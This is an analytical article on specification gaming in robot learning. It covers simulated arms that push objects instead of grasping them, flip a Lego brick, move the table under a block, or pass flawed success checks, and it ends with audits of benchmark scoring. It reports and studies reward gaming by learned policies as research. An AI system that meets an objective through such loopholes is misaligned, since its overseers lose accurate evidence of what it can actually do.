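Relabelling can also reward the robot for leaving the block alone. If the robot never reaches the block, the block's starting position becomes the goal, as Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They instead keep the episodes in which the robot affected the object, which they identify by checking whether a learned model would predict a different movement of the object if the robot weren't there. This made learning up to four times as efficient in their experiments. The filter removes episodes without contact, but it doesn't favour grasping over shoving, because both affect the block.

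### When the shortcut does not appear

Putting the goal in the air rules out pushing as a substitute for grasping only if an object on the table is outside the goal's tolerance. In their pick-and-place task, Andrychowicz and colleagues put the goal 10 to 45 cm up "in order to force the robot to grasp (and not just push)". Their box was 5 cm wide, so its centre was 2.5 cm above the table when it lay flat. If they measured the goal's height from the table top, the lowest goal was 7.5 cm above the centre of a box directly beneath it, just outside their 7 cm tolerance. With the goal 1 cm lower, a box pushed directly beneath it would have counted as a success without leaving the table.

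The task becomes much harder to learn when every goal is in the air. Andrychowicz and colleagues at first couldn't train any policy for it without starting half of the episodes with the box already in the gripper. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, also from 2017, left out this head start and needed demonstrations to solve the task, because hindsight relabelling alone always failed. This is probably because pushes only move the box to places on the table, so relabelling them gives no examples of reaching a goal above it. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that they could do without the head start if some goals were on the table and others in the air. But a push is again enough in the episodes with a goal on the table.

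The shortcut also fails if the object can't slide to the goal, for example because it tips over, sticks to the surface or meets a raised edge. If pushing is possible but less reliable than grasping, an outcome reward favours grasping, as in the third row of the table above. This might happen with a ball that rolls past its goal when pushed, if the check requires it to stop there.

Training changes a policy less if the policy already grasps well. When all eight attempts succeed, as in the last row, every advantage is zero, and Li and colleagues exclude such groups from training. Shortcuts are therefore more likely when the policy still grasps poorly after learning from demonstrations, which is also when developers have most reason to use reinforcement learning. Discounted rewards, however, still favour the faster method when both always succeed.

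When the goal is on the table and the object slides easily, a policy may push the object even if its training data contain no pushing. *Physics-informed Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning under Hybrid Contact Dynamics* (2026) tested a learned pick-and-place policy on a real robot for 20 episodes and scored it by the object's distance from the centre of the table. In at least one successful episode, the robot slid the object there instead of lifting it, although the demonstrations had not explicitly shown sliding.

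### How this differs from a badly chosen bonus

Designers often add intermediate rewards to guide the policy towards the goal, but the policy can learn to collect these without doing the task. The Lego-stacking robot flipped its brick because it received a bonus based on the height of the brick's underside. In that case the reward scored the wrong behaviour higher. In the pushing case the final objective scores both methods equally, so the method the policy learns depends on speed, reliability or exploration.

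The usual fix for a bad bonus is to remove it. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) warns that shaped rewards may bias a policy towards worse behaviour, and uses a binary goal reward instead. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried rewards based on the object's distance from the goal, and their policies failed at every task. Some learned not to touch the box because moving it in the wrong direction reduced the reward. With binary rewards and relabelling, the policies solved all three tasks almost perfectly.

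A binary reward for the object's position is the same whether the robot pushes the object into place or grasps it and moves it there. Removing intermediate rewards can even make the shortcut more likely, if one of them rewarded grasping. Potential-based shaping, which rewards progress without changing which policies are optimal, doesn't help either, because it leaves pushing and grasping equally good under the objective.

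The two faults also look different in the results. A policy that exploits a bad bonus tends to have a high return and a low success rate, but one that pushes instead of grasping scores well on both. Comparing the two measures can therefore expose only the first fault.

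## Recorded cases of robots reaching the goal by another route

Reports of simulated robots reaching a goal by an unintended route date from at least 1996. Most are anecdotes, given in a video or in a sentence or two of a paper about something else. They usually make clear what the robot did and which part of the objective allowed it, but rarely how often it happened. The robots in the older cases learned from scratch, whereas the policy in the best-documented recent case was first trained on 1,000 demonstrations of the intended behaviour.

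### The arm with the disabled gripper

In a 2015 project, Ecarlat and colleagues used a simulated robot arm to explore ways of moving a small box on a table. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of stories from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms, describes the project. These algorithms make random changes to a population of candidate controllers and keep those that score well. Most look for a single best controller, but the project used MAP-Elites, which keeps the best one it finds for each of many different outcomes. The aim was to collect controllers that could together move the box to as many places on the table as possible. When the gripper worked, the algorithm found controllers that grasped the box and some that threw it into a basket.

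The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close. They expected the arm to push the box around clumsily, but some controllers still picked it up. The arm started with its fingers closed and pushed the box towards its own base. It then moved the gripper in closer and swept it fast across the table, so that the collision forced the fingers apart and wedged the box between them. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions.

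The designers expected the robot to push the box, but it grasped it instead. The reverse happens when a robot pushes a puck that it was meant to lift. Both are possible because the score depends only on where the object ends up. In the box task, only the motor commands ruled out grasping, so a controller that found another way to grasp lost no credit.

The search method, MAP-Elites, probably helped too. The arm can move a box to more places by holding it than by pushing it, and MAP-Elites adds a controller to its collection for each new place. It also needs to find a forced grasp only once, because it stores that controller and keeps varying it. Training a policy on its average success rate would tend to eliminate a behavior that worked one time in a hundred.

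*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* lists this case among exploited simulator bugs, but it may not belong there, because a real gripper can also give way if something hits it hard enough. Whether the forced grasp relied on a fault in the simulated physics depends on how much force the simulated fingers resisted compared with real ones.

In a 1996 case, Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to bring the hand of a simulated arm, OSCAR-6, to a target point in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, training took five times as long as before. When they watched the arm, they found that the change had switched off its main motor, which turned the whole arm towards the target. The networks had learned to reach the target without it by turning the elbow slowly away and then whipping it back, so that inertia swung the entire robot round a little. The arm repeated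 this until the hand arrived.

The objective covered only the hand's position, so a robot that flung itself around in stages met it as well as one that simply turned. Training had slowed down, which alerted the researchers to a problem that a success rate measured at the end would not have revealed.

### The Lego brick turned upside down

The flipped Lego brick is the best-known manipulation example, and its details are often slightly wrong in retelling. It comes from Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, who trained a simulated arm to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. A reward for stacking alone taught the policy nothing, since random movement almost never stacks two bricks. So they added bonuses for completing parts of the task:

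| State of the episode | Reward per step |
| --- | --- |
| Fingertips around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1.00 |

The second bonus was meant to reward grasping, but it measured the brick's height, on the reasoning that a brick can be 3 cm up "only … if the arm is holding the brick". While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues found that the robot was flipping the brick over. They attribute this to the code calculating the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick.

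Krakovna and colleagues identify the point as the brick's bottom face. The robot received a fixed bonus for having that face above about 3 cm, though their description of it as rewarded "for the height" of the face suggests that the reward grew with height. A reward that grew with height would have favored putting the brick upside down on top of the other one, or holding it as high as the arm could reach. Under the fixed bonus, extra height earned nothing more, which explains why the robot just flipped the brick, an easy way to get the face above the threshold.

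If the brick has height H, its bottom face is at height 0 when the brick stands the right way up on the table and at height H when it lies upside down, even though it hasn't left the table. The brick's centre is at roughly H/2 either way, so the robot would have received no bonus for the flip if the code had measured the centre's height. The designers' reasoning about the 3 cm threshold was sound for a point like the centre, but not for the point on the bottom face that the code used.

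Stacking would have scored higher than flipping under this reward. If the bonuses had the values in the table at the time, a robot that flips the brick by step 20 and leaves it there collects 0.25 per step for the remaining 130 steps, a total of 32.5. A robot that completes the stack by step 50 collects about 100. But flipping scored far more than a failed grasp, and failed grasps were most of what an untrained policy produced. The policy got stuck on flipping because it had never completed a stack.

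Popov and colleagues mention another failure that came from the same bonus. In some runs the robot picked up the brick correctly but did not stack it, because it would stop receiving the grasping reward before it received the one for stacking. Holding the brick earns 0.25 per step, while letting go earns 1.00 per step if the stack holds and, in the simplest case, nothing if the brick falls off. Letting go therefore has the higher expected reward only if the robot succeeds in more than a quarter of its attempts, and a robot that never lets go won't get the practice it needs to reach that rate.

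With additional rewards that rose smoothly as the hand approached the brick and the brick approached the stack, the policies learned the whole sequence and succeeded in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. The researchers also trained a policy without intermediate rewards. They started episodes at random points along successful runs from an earlier controller, so the robot was often already close to a finished stack. A reward for stacking alone was then enough for the policy to learn the task within a million steps. This method removes the reward for flipping, but it requires a controller or a person who can already do the task.

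The same measurement error had appeared earlier in a simulation with no robot arm. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes an experiment in which Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some earned a high score just by being tall. He then switched to the distance between the ground and the block that had been lowest at the start. Some creatures now scored almost ten times better than before. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, swinging the foot high into the air. Like the Lego reward, the score tracked one fixed point on a body and was valid only while that point stayed at the bottom. Krcah discovered the trick by looking at the creatures, because the scores alone were consistent with excellent jumping.

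### The arm that moved the table

*Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018) is a public list of such cases that other researchers add to. In one entry, a simulated arm was supposed to slide a block to a target position on a table. The arm moved the table instead, and the block went with it. According to the list, a user named Chopra reported this in 2018 as an issue with FetchPush, a pushing task in OpenAI's Gym collection of training environments. The policy had learned by hindsight experience replay.

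In FetchPush, the goal is a set of three coordinates for the block, which the simulator compares with the block's current coordinates, according to the current documentation from the Farama Foundation, which now maintains the environment. The goal always lies on the table top, so a push can reach it. The coordinates are measured relative to the room rather than the table, so if the table can move, moving it can also change the block's coordinates.

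Let t be the position of the table and b the position of the block on it, measured from the table's corner. The block's position in the room is t + b, and the check becomes

success if ‖t + b − g‖ < ε

The designers wanted the robot to move the block relative to the table, but moving the table by the same amount gives the same result. As long as friction holds the block in place, shifting the table 10 cm to the left carries the block 10 cm to the left. The block's three coordinates are the same either way, so a tighter tolerance wouldn't help. If the goal were defined relative to the table, moving the table would leave the block's distance from the goal unchanged and score nothing. Fastening the table to the floor would also work, without any change to the scoring.

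Hindsight relabelling may have made it easier for the robot to learn to shove the table. If the arm accidentally leans on the table early in training and the block ends up somewhere new, relabelling makes that place the goal and counts the episode as a success. Chuck and colleagues filter out episodes in which the robot had no effect on the block, but this might not remove these episodes, because the robot did cause the block to move.

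This case has the weakest evidence of the group, a single user's report with no record of how often it happened or how far the table moved. It is also hard to classify. The robot exploited a gap in the goal, because the reward would have accepted the result however the table came to slide. Many real tables slide when an arm pushes on them, but if the simulated table was much lighter than the designers intended, or if a heavy one slid too easily, the robot also exploited an error in the simulation.

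### Pushing a can after 1,000 demonstrations of grasping

The strongest modern case comes from SimpleVLA-RL, which Li and colleagues published in September 2025. Unlike the robots in the older cases, its policy was first trained on demonstrations, all of which used the intended behaviour. It still moved away from that behaviour once training rewarded only success.

The policy was OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model built on a language model with seven billion parameters. It received a single camera image, a written instruction and the current joint positions of two simulated arms. Li and colleagues first trained it to imitate 1,000 demonstrations of each of 12 tasks from RoboTwin 2.0. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in 1,000 simulated scenes per task, using an outcome reward and no KL penalty. In tests on 100 scenes per task that it hadn't trained on, its average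 success rate across the 12 tasks was 38.3% after imitation and 68.8% after reinforcement learning.

In the "move can pot" task, the robot has to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, carried it over and put it down. After reinforcement learning, it pushed the can straight into place without picking it up. The researchers saw the same change in "place A2B left" and "place A2B right", two tasks where the robot has to put object A beside object B. They named the behaviour "pushcut", short for a push-driven shortcut.

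The reward allowed this because it depended entirely on the simulator's success check, which accepted a pushed can. Executing actions in blocks may also have helped the model discover the push. On RoboTwin it outputs 25 actions at a time and carries them all out before it takes in a new image, so it chooses actions only six times in a run of about 150 steps. If the fingers miss the can early in a block, the arm can't react before the block ends, which makes an accidental push more likely. This explanation is a guess, since Li and colleagues describe the result but not how the model first came to push the can.

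"SimpleVLA-RL" presents the robot pushing the can as a good sign and compares it to the "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that began to reconsider its own reasoning during training with outcome rewards. The push may not have been a fault, because an instruction to move a can doesn't rule out pushing it.

The paper doesn't report what share of successes were pushes, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from pushing. In the can task, the success rate rose from 28.1% to 61.2%. If the robot still grasped successfully as often as before and all the additional successes were pushes, then pushes made up 33.1 of the 61.2 points, or 54% of successes. The share could be close to 100% if pushing also replaced the old grasps, or small if the policy mostly learned to grasp better and the pictures in the paper show only a few striking episodes.

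The results on five tasks contain a hint. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that had seen only 100 demonstrations per task, to test how much the starting point matters. The table gives success rates before and after reinforcement learning, with the gain in percentage points.

| Task | Pushing reported | 100 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move can pot | yes | 9.4% → 51.6% (+42.2) | 28.1% → 61.2% (+33.1) |
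| Place A2B left | yes | 7.8% → 25.0% (+17.2) | 37.5% → 45.3% (+7.8) |
| Place A2B right | yes | 7.8% → 27.2% (+19.4) | 28.7% → 37.5% (+8.8) |
| Place phone stand | no | 10.1% → 18.8% (+8.7) | 17.1% → 39.6% (+22.5) |
| Pick dual bottles | no | 1.2% → 4.3% (+3.1) | 29.7% → 68.3% (+38.6) |

With 100 demonstrations, the three tasks where the researchers reported pushing had the three largest gains. Putting a phone on a stand and picking up two bottles, which both seem to require a real grasp, gained less. A low starting point can explain the poor result for the bottles, but not for the phone task, which started higher than any other and gained only 8.7 points. The pattern did not hold with 1,000 demonstrations, where the bottle task gained most and the two A2B tasks gained least.

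One possible explanation is that a policy that grasps badly improves fastest on tasks that don't require grasping, and that this advantage shrinks once it has learned to grasp from more demonstrations. This would fit the account in which training favors the more reliable method. But five tasks are very few, and they differ in other ways, such as how precisely the robot has to place the object. The paper also doesn't report whether the policies trained on 100 demonstrations pushed at all. Counting pushes and grasps in recorded episodes at both demonstration counts would test the idea directly. This would be easy because the simulator tracks the object's height and its contact with the fingers at every step.

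The gains of 8 or 9 points on the A2B tasks could owe a good deal to chance, because each score rests on 100 test scenes, which the researchers ran three times. The can task is therefore the only one of the three where the robot found a new way to move the object and also showed a large, clear improvement with the full set of demonstrations. "Place A2B left" had the smallest gain of the 12 tasks in the main experiment, so discovering the push evidently did not make that task easy.

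Pushing may also complicate comparisons with other models. On the can task, SimpleVLA-RL scored 61.2%, well ahead of π0 at 41.0% and RDT at 33.0%, two vision-language-action models trained only by imitation. That lead is valid under the benchmark's own criterion. But if many of SimpleVLA-RL's successes came from sliding the can, which the other two models were taught to lift, the ranking might change in a scene where the can has to go over an obstacle.

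The experiments on physical robots don't show whether the push works outside the simulator, because none of the four tasks tested was the can task or an A2B task. Li and colleagues ran the policy on two real arms without further training, with 50 trials per task. The average success rate was 38.5%, up from 17.5% for the version trained only by imitation. The paper's text lists the tasks as stacking bowls, handing over a block, picking up a bottle and pressing a bell, but the results table lists placing an empty cup instead of handing over a block.

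The bottle task gives some reason to doubt that pushing would work reliably outside simulation. The researchers report that the real bottle falls over unless the arm lines up correctly at the first attempt, and even after reinforcement learning the robot succeeded in only 14% of trials. A can is lower and more stable than most bottles, but whether it slides or tips still depends on the friction under it and how high the hand makes contact. A policy that learned to push on a simulated table has also learned that table's friction. RoboTwin's training scenes vary the clutter, lighting and table height, which should help more with a misjudged contact height than with a different surface.

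### The cube that was already close enough

A success check can also accept the wrong episodes when no policy has trained on it. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from tests of a model that plans by predicting the results of its actions. The model learns from recorded episodes and receives no reward, so it could not have learned what the check would accept.

In the test, the robot gets a picture of a goal scene and has to recreate it. One of the ten tasks involves an arm and a single cube. The researchers took a recording of a scripted controller picking up the cube and placing it elsewhere, chose one frame as the starting point, and used the frame 25 steps later as the goal. The robot had 50 steps to reach it. The original check accepted an episode if the cube's centre came within 4 cm of its position in the goal picture, regardless of where the gripper was.

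In one episode shown in the paper, the gripper never reached its position in the goal picture. The check still recorded a success because the cube stayed within 4 cm of its target throughout. Fu and colleagues call such successes "degenerate" and "spurious".

The short interval between start and goal explains how this could happen. The recordings run at 20 frames per second and last about ten seconds, so the goal is only 1.25 seconds after the start. For much of a pick-and-place episode, the arm is moving toward or away from the cube, and the cube stays still. If the start and goal frames both come from one of those stretches, only the arm differs between them. Matching the goal image would require moving the arm, but the check measures only the position of the cube, which is already in the right place before the episode begins. A robot that did nothing would pass, and this happened often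 in the researchers' control runs.

This was a false success but hardly specification gaming in the usual sense, because nothing had optimised the policy against the check. The scoring still has the same flaw that let SimpleVLA-RL's robot push the can, since the check depends only on the object's position. If someone had used this check as an outcome reward, training would have reinforced whatever the robot did, including standing still, in every episode where the cube was already close enough.

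Fu and colleagues repaired the check by also requiring the end of the arm to be within 4 cm of its position in the goal picture. This rules out the episode they show, but the check still compares positions at a single moment, so a robot could pass by knocking the cube to its target and then moving its empty gripper to the right spot. That would be difficult if the goal picture showed the gripper holding the cube above the table, because the cube would have to stay in the air. If the picture was taken just after the cube had been put down, the robot would only need to bring its gripper to within 4 cm of the right place.

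## When an unplanned method is an error and when it is a solution

It is easy to judge the episode in which the cube passed the check without moving, because the robot did nothing to it. The pushed can is harder to judge because the robot did put it beside the pot, but without the grasp that every demonstration contained. People who agree on all the facts of such an episode can still disagree about whether it is specification gaming, because that depends on what the designers wanted, and designers rarely write that down in full.

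### The case for calling it a solution

The argument has three premises: the instruction specified an outcome (a can next to a pot), the robot brought about that outcome, and a person who specifies an outcome without a method leaves the method to the robot. If all three are true, a push fulfils the instruction just as well as a grasp.

Li and colleagues add that reinforcement learning after imitation is most valuable when it finds something the demonstrators didn't show, since imitation already reproduces their method. They call the push "a more efficient solution" and argue that rewarding each stage of a grasp would have ruled it out.

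The simulator can confirm that the can arrived, so the premise most open to dispute is that the instruction leaves the method to the robot. People omit conditions from instructions because they take them for granted. Someone who wants a can moved presumably also wants the pot left standing, so an instruction that specifies no method doesn't permit every method. But anyone who calls the push an error should be able to name the condition it broke. The robot grasps the can in every demonstration, but this is weak evidence that grasping was a condition, because scripts generated the demonstrations and the grasp may only reflect how somebody wrote the script.

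A success check can also be too strict. Song and colleagues count it as an error, a "silent failure", when a check rejects an episode that fulfils the instruction. In one of their examples, a robot puts a stapler on a mat and lets go, but the check rejects the result because the stapler is turned by 5 degrees, which the instruction doesn't forbid. When they repaired such checks, they removed every condition that the instruction doesn't mention. By that standard, adding a grasp requirement to the can task would make its check worse unless the instruction changed too.

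The comparison with DeepSeek-R1's "Aha Moment" adds little to this case. Li and colleagues make it because both behaviours were new and emerged from reinforcement learning, which is also true of flipping the Lego brick. Novelty is evidence that the policy explored, but it doesn't show whether the method it found is good.

### The case for calling it an error

One objection is that readers take a benchmark score as evidence of a skill. They conclude from a high score on a pick-and-place task that the policy can grasp, which is wrong if the policy pushed the object instead.

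Meta-World's designers intended its scores to reflect a range of skills. Yu and colleagues describe reaching, pushing and grasping as "basic behavioral building blocks" that the 50 tasks recombine. McLean and colleagues write that agents must "master diverse skills", and they distinguish tasks that involve applying force to an object, such as closing a door, from tasks that require a grasp, such as pick-place. If a policy can solve a task from the grasping group by pushing, the benchmark tests fewer skills than its task list suggests.

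This matters most for experiments on learning new tasks quickly. Yu and colleagues point out that closing a drawer and pushing a block can look almost the same from some starting positions. They welcome this overlap because it helps a policy apply what it learned on one task to another. But if a policy trained on pushing then solves pick-and-place within a few attempts by pushing again, it would be scored as having learned a new skill when it had only reused an old one.

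The objection is weaker for the can task, whose name and goal are about moving the can. The objection also concerns what readers conclude from the score, since the robot might be excellent at moving cans.

The other objection is that the shortcut may stop working when the scene changes. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on robot hands, gives some support for this. It reports that policies often exploit simulated physics that differs from the real world, typically unrealistic friction, and then fail on real robots. But those policies were learning to grasp. A grasp depends on friction at the fingers, just as a push depends on friction at the table, so a policy that does the task the intended way may also fail elsewhere. Researchers therefore have to measure how fragile each method is.

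### Testing an algorithm or building a robot

Krakovna and colleagues explain that the same behaviour can be good or bad depending on what people want from the algorithm. Researchers who develop learning algorithms want to know whether an algorithm can achieve the objective they give it. For them, exploiting a loophole is "a good sign", because the algorithm found a new way to do exactly what the objective required. The loophole is a problem for someone who wants a robot to stack Lego bricks.

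Whether an unplanned method is an error or a solution depends on the purpose of the task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts from AI researchers, describes a simulated humanoid robot that Batra and colleagues used to search for as many different ways of walking as possible. After they removed the rule that ended an episode when the robot's torso dropped too low, the robot fell over and learned to propel itself along the ground with its hips, its feet barely touching the floor. This was a useful result in a search for variety, but it would have been an error if the goal had been a robot that walks.

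The two perspectives are compatible as long as nobody uses a result from one to answer a question from the other. That mistake is easy to make in robot manipulation, because researchers use the same success rate to compare algorithms and to show what a robot can do.

Loopholes can also matter when the aim is only to compare algorithms. Suppose one algorithm is quick to discover pushes and another is better at learning precise grasps. The first will win on a benchmark that accepts pushes, but the second may win on one that doesn't. Both comparisons are fair under their own objectives, but a researcher interested in grasping would choose the wrong algorithm by relying on the benchmark that accepts pushes. The problem may grow as algorithms improve, because a success check that was good enough for older policies may not be for newer ones. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a strong algorithm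 can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

"Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity" places unexpected solutions on a spectrum and says "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". At one end is a simulated robot arm that flipped a brick over instead of stacking it. At the other is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which some players at first thought was an operator's mistake. Move 37 is uncontroversial as a solution because the rules of Go define winning completely, and people wanted only a legal win from the program. ALEGO-stacking robot's success check, by contrast, covers only part of what people want from the robot.

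### Three tests for a shortcut

Even without an objective way to tell gaming from ingenuity, it helps to ask three practical questions about a shortcut.

Under the **instruction test**, an unplanned method is an error if the instruction's wording requires a different one. Some of Meta-World's descriptions specify a method with the word "grasp" or "pick". For example, the box task's description is "Grasp the cover and close the box with it", but its success check requires only that the cover be within 8 cm of its target. A robot that nudged the cover into place would pass the check but fail the instruction test. Song and colleagues found a similar case on RoboTwin 2.0, where the policy π0.5 passed a check while holding a roller in one gripper, although the instruction required both grippers. Sometimes the motion itself is the result the person wants, as when the instruction is to shake a bottle.

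This test can be applied without knowing anyone's private intentions, but it depends heavily on casual wording. One Meta-World description is "Kick a soccer into the goal", but the only robot is an arm, so it would be unreasonable to fail it for not literally kicking. Rewording an instruction can also change the verdict. A robot that pushes a can would pass if the instruction were "move the can" but fail if it were "pick up the can and put it down".

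The acceptance test is whether the person who set the task would accept the result after watching the robot. It can cover conditions that nobody thought to write down. Song and colleagues use a version of it as their standard, in which a person reads the instruction, looks at the scene and decides whether the robot did what was asked. Two annotators independently agreed with every error the audit reported, but the audit counted only errors that were clear from the pictures, so this agreement is weak evidence about borderline cases.

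Whether a method is judged an error or a solution also depends on what the person judging it can see. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated claw and chose the one that looked closer to the goal. One policy learned to hover the claw in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. In a simulator, a second camera angle or a reading of the contact forces would also show that the claw was not holding the object.

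A person may also reject a good solution because they don't yet understand it. In another of the accounts, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design quantum optics experiments. He believed that the equipment he had allowed it to use could produce an entangled state of at most nine dimensions, but the program found one with ten. It took him days of discussion with his supervisor to work out that the design was valid and used a technique from the early 1990s. If he had judged it at first sight, he might well have attributed it to a bug. The test should therefore be whether the person would accept the result once they understood how the robot achieved it.

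A method fails the **changed-scene test** if it stops working reliably after a change that leaves the intended behaviour working. For example, if grasping is intended, pushing fails when a change to the scene lowers its success rate from 90% to 20% but lowers that of grasping only from 80% to 78%. Dharna and colleagues describe a circuit that would probably fail the test completely. An evolutionary algorithm had to configure a circuit to produce a steady signal, and it earned a near-perfect score with one that worked as a radio receiver and amplified signals from nearby computers. In a room without computers, a real oscillator would keep working, but the receiver would have nothing to amplify.

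The changed-scene test must use only changes under which the intended behaviour still works, because every method fails under some change. This makes the test one-sided, since it excludes cases such as a can that is too heavy to lift or too wide for the fingers, which cannot be grasped but might still be pushed. A fair comparison of two methods would include changes that favour each, in proportion to how often the robot will meet them. It should also compare whole policies, since a robot might push when the way is clear and grasp when there is an obstacle.

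### Applying the tests to hard cases

The table applies the tests to five cases. The glass of water is a thought experiment, and so is the stiffening of the dial.

| Case | Instruction test | Acceptance test | Changed-scene test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed can pushed next to a pot | passes | probably passes | fails on a rubber mat |
| Open glass of water pushed to the same spot | passes | passes if nothing spills | fails on a rubber mat |
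| Dial pushed through 180 degrees with closed fingers | passes | probably passes | depends on the hand's path if the dial is stiff |
| Lego brick flipped instead of stacked | fails | fails | passes |
| Table moved under a block | depends on how the goal is defined | probably fails | fails if the table is fixed to the floor |

**The can.** A slow push at height h tips a can over, instead of sliding it, if

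h > r / μ

where r is the can's radius and μ is the coefficient of friction between the can and the surface. (This ignores friction between the finger and the can.) For a can with a radius of 3.3 cm, the limit is 11 cm on a smooth table with μ = 0.3, but only 4.1 cm on a rubber mat with μ = 0.8. A hand that pushes at a height of 6 cm slides the can across the table and knocks it over on the mat. Lifting the can works on both.

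The distance check gives the same result for a glass of water as for the can, but a person watching would also want the water to stay in the glass. Requiring a grasp would be a poor substitute for that unstated condition. When a glass accelerates steadily at a rate a, the surface of the water tilts with a slope of a/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, whether the hand is pushing the glass or carrying it upright. At 1 m/s², the water in a glass with a radius of 3.5 cm rises by about 3.6 mm at the edge. A jerky carry can therefore spill more than a smooth push.

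**The stiff dial.** Because the description fixes only the angle, a robot that stops halfway fails the instruction test however it holds the dial, and one that pushes the dial all the way round passes. Now suppose that the dial is stiff and takes a torque of 0.2 newton-metres to turn. If the hand pushes 5 cm from the centre and always in the same direction, the force it needs after turning the dial by an angle φ is

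F = 0.2 / (0.05 · cos φ) newtons

The straight push takes 4 newtons at the start and 8 at 60 degrees. An arm that can exert at most 10 newtons stalls at about 66 degrees. If the dial were ten times looser, the arm would reach about 88 degrees, where a little momentum could carry the dial further. A hand that follows the dial's arc needs 4 newtons throughout, whether it grips the dial or pushes it. So the straight push fails the changed-scene test, but pushing along the arc does not.

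Flipping the brick is the clearest failure of the five, yet it passes the changed-scene test, which shows that a method can be very robust and still achieve the wrong thing. Flipping would probably earn its bonus on many different tables, and the other brick's position doesn't matter. Stacking is far more sensitive to such changes.

Moving the table to move the block passes the instruction test only if the goal is a point in the room. Even then, most people would reject the result because everything else on the table moved too. But someone who only wanted the block under a fixed camera might find it clever, especially if the table were a light tray.

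### When the tests disagree

The brick and the can get opposite results because the tests measure different things. The instruction and acceptance tests check whether the robot did the task in this episode, while the changed-scene test checks where else the method would work. A robot that fails only the changed-scene test has succeeded, but in a limited range of scenes, so the pushed can counts as a success. The flipped brick is a failure no matter how many tables the flip works on, because the robot did not do the task.

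The instruction and acceptance tests can also conflict. If the robot pushes the glass to the right place but spills the water, it passes the instruction test and fails the acceptance test. The acceptance test should decide in this case, because nearly everyone who gives such an instruction assumes the water will stay in the glass.

The box cover is the reverse case, since the robot breaks the instruction by closing the box without grasping the cover, but a person who just wants a closed box would be satisfied. That person's view should count in a home, but a benchmark should judge the robot by the wording of the instruction, because people who read the score can learn what the robot did only from the task description. If the designers don't care about the grasp, they can remove it from the instruction.

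### Faults in the policy and faults in the claim

Much of the dispute is about two complaints. One is that the policy does something its user doesn't want, and the other is that somebody described the policy's success wrongly. The first applies to a policy that spills water, however people describe the result. Neither may apply to a policy that pushes the can, depending on what people say about it.

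Li and colleagues' policy succeeded in 61.2% of test scenes on the can task, but whether that score is enough evidence depends on the claim being made. It is enough to show that the policy moves a can next to a pot in about 61% of those scenes, whatever the mixture of pushes and grasps. We would need a count of the grasps to say that it can pick up a can and put it down in 61% of them, and tests on other surfaces and with obstacles in the way to say that it would do as well in a real kitchen.

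A learning algorithm can work correctly and still produce a faulty policy. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a badly specified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". The Lego robot's training worked as designed but produced a policy that was useless for stacking. The remedy was to change the reward, because a better algorithm would only have found the flip sooner.

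The dial task can involve both faults. A policy that stops after a quarter-turn hasn't done what the description requires, and a researcher who reports that it learned to turn the dial 180 degrees has made a false claim. Retraining the policy would correct both faults, but rewording the report would correct only the claim.

The distinction also affects how to rank policies. Suppose a new policy picks up the can and places it correctly in 55% of the test scenes, while an older one slides it into place in 61%. A ranking by success rate alone puts the older policy first, because it is better at getting cans next to pots in those scenes. But the new policy is better at picking up cans, and it would probably do better on a rubber mat, where sliding is harder.

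## What a reported success rate does and does not show

Since 2025, several groups have audited simulated manipulation benchmarks to check how well the scores match what the robots did. The share of verdicts they found to be wrong ranges from a few percent to nearly half, mainly because they measured different things. Some looked for episodes in which the robot passed without doing what the instruction asked. Others added requirements on how the robot moves, which the original benchmarks did not have.

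### How often success checks give the wrong verdict

Song and colleagues audited 142 tasks from three suites: RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365, which simulates household tasks, and RoboDojo, a newer suite for general-purpose robot policies. Their tool, SimAudit, uses a large language model to look for situations that a check would misjudge. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes down what the instruction requires and, separately, what the check's code accepts.
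2. It proposes up to four situations per task in which the two would disagree, and predicts the check's verdict on each.
3. It writes a short program that produces the situation in the unmodified simulator, using the robot's own motions where possible, and runs the original check.
4. A second model decides from pictures whether the verdict was wrong. It sees the instruction and the verdict but never the code, so the check's logic can't sway it.

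The first model proposed 568 situations, and in 183 of them the check returned the predicted verdict. The second model rejected about two-thirds of the 183. On RoboTwin 2.0, this was usually because the situation could arise only if the program teleported an object into place. After removing duplicates, Song and colleagues had 61 defects in 49 tasks, about a third of the total number of tasks.

| Suite | Defects that allow false successes | Defects that cause silent failures | Typical defect |
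| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 20 | 11 | check reads the command sent to the gripper, not the state of its fingers |
| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 | a straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it |
| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 | the digit 8 fails after a half turn that leaves it looking the same |

The true number is probably higher, because the first model could propose only four situations per task. Two annotators reviewed 50 of the situations that the second model rejected and found no real defects. This is good evidence that the second model wasn't too strict, but the review didn't cover situations that the first model did not propose.

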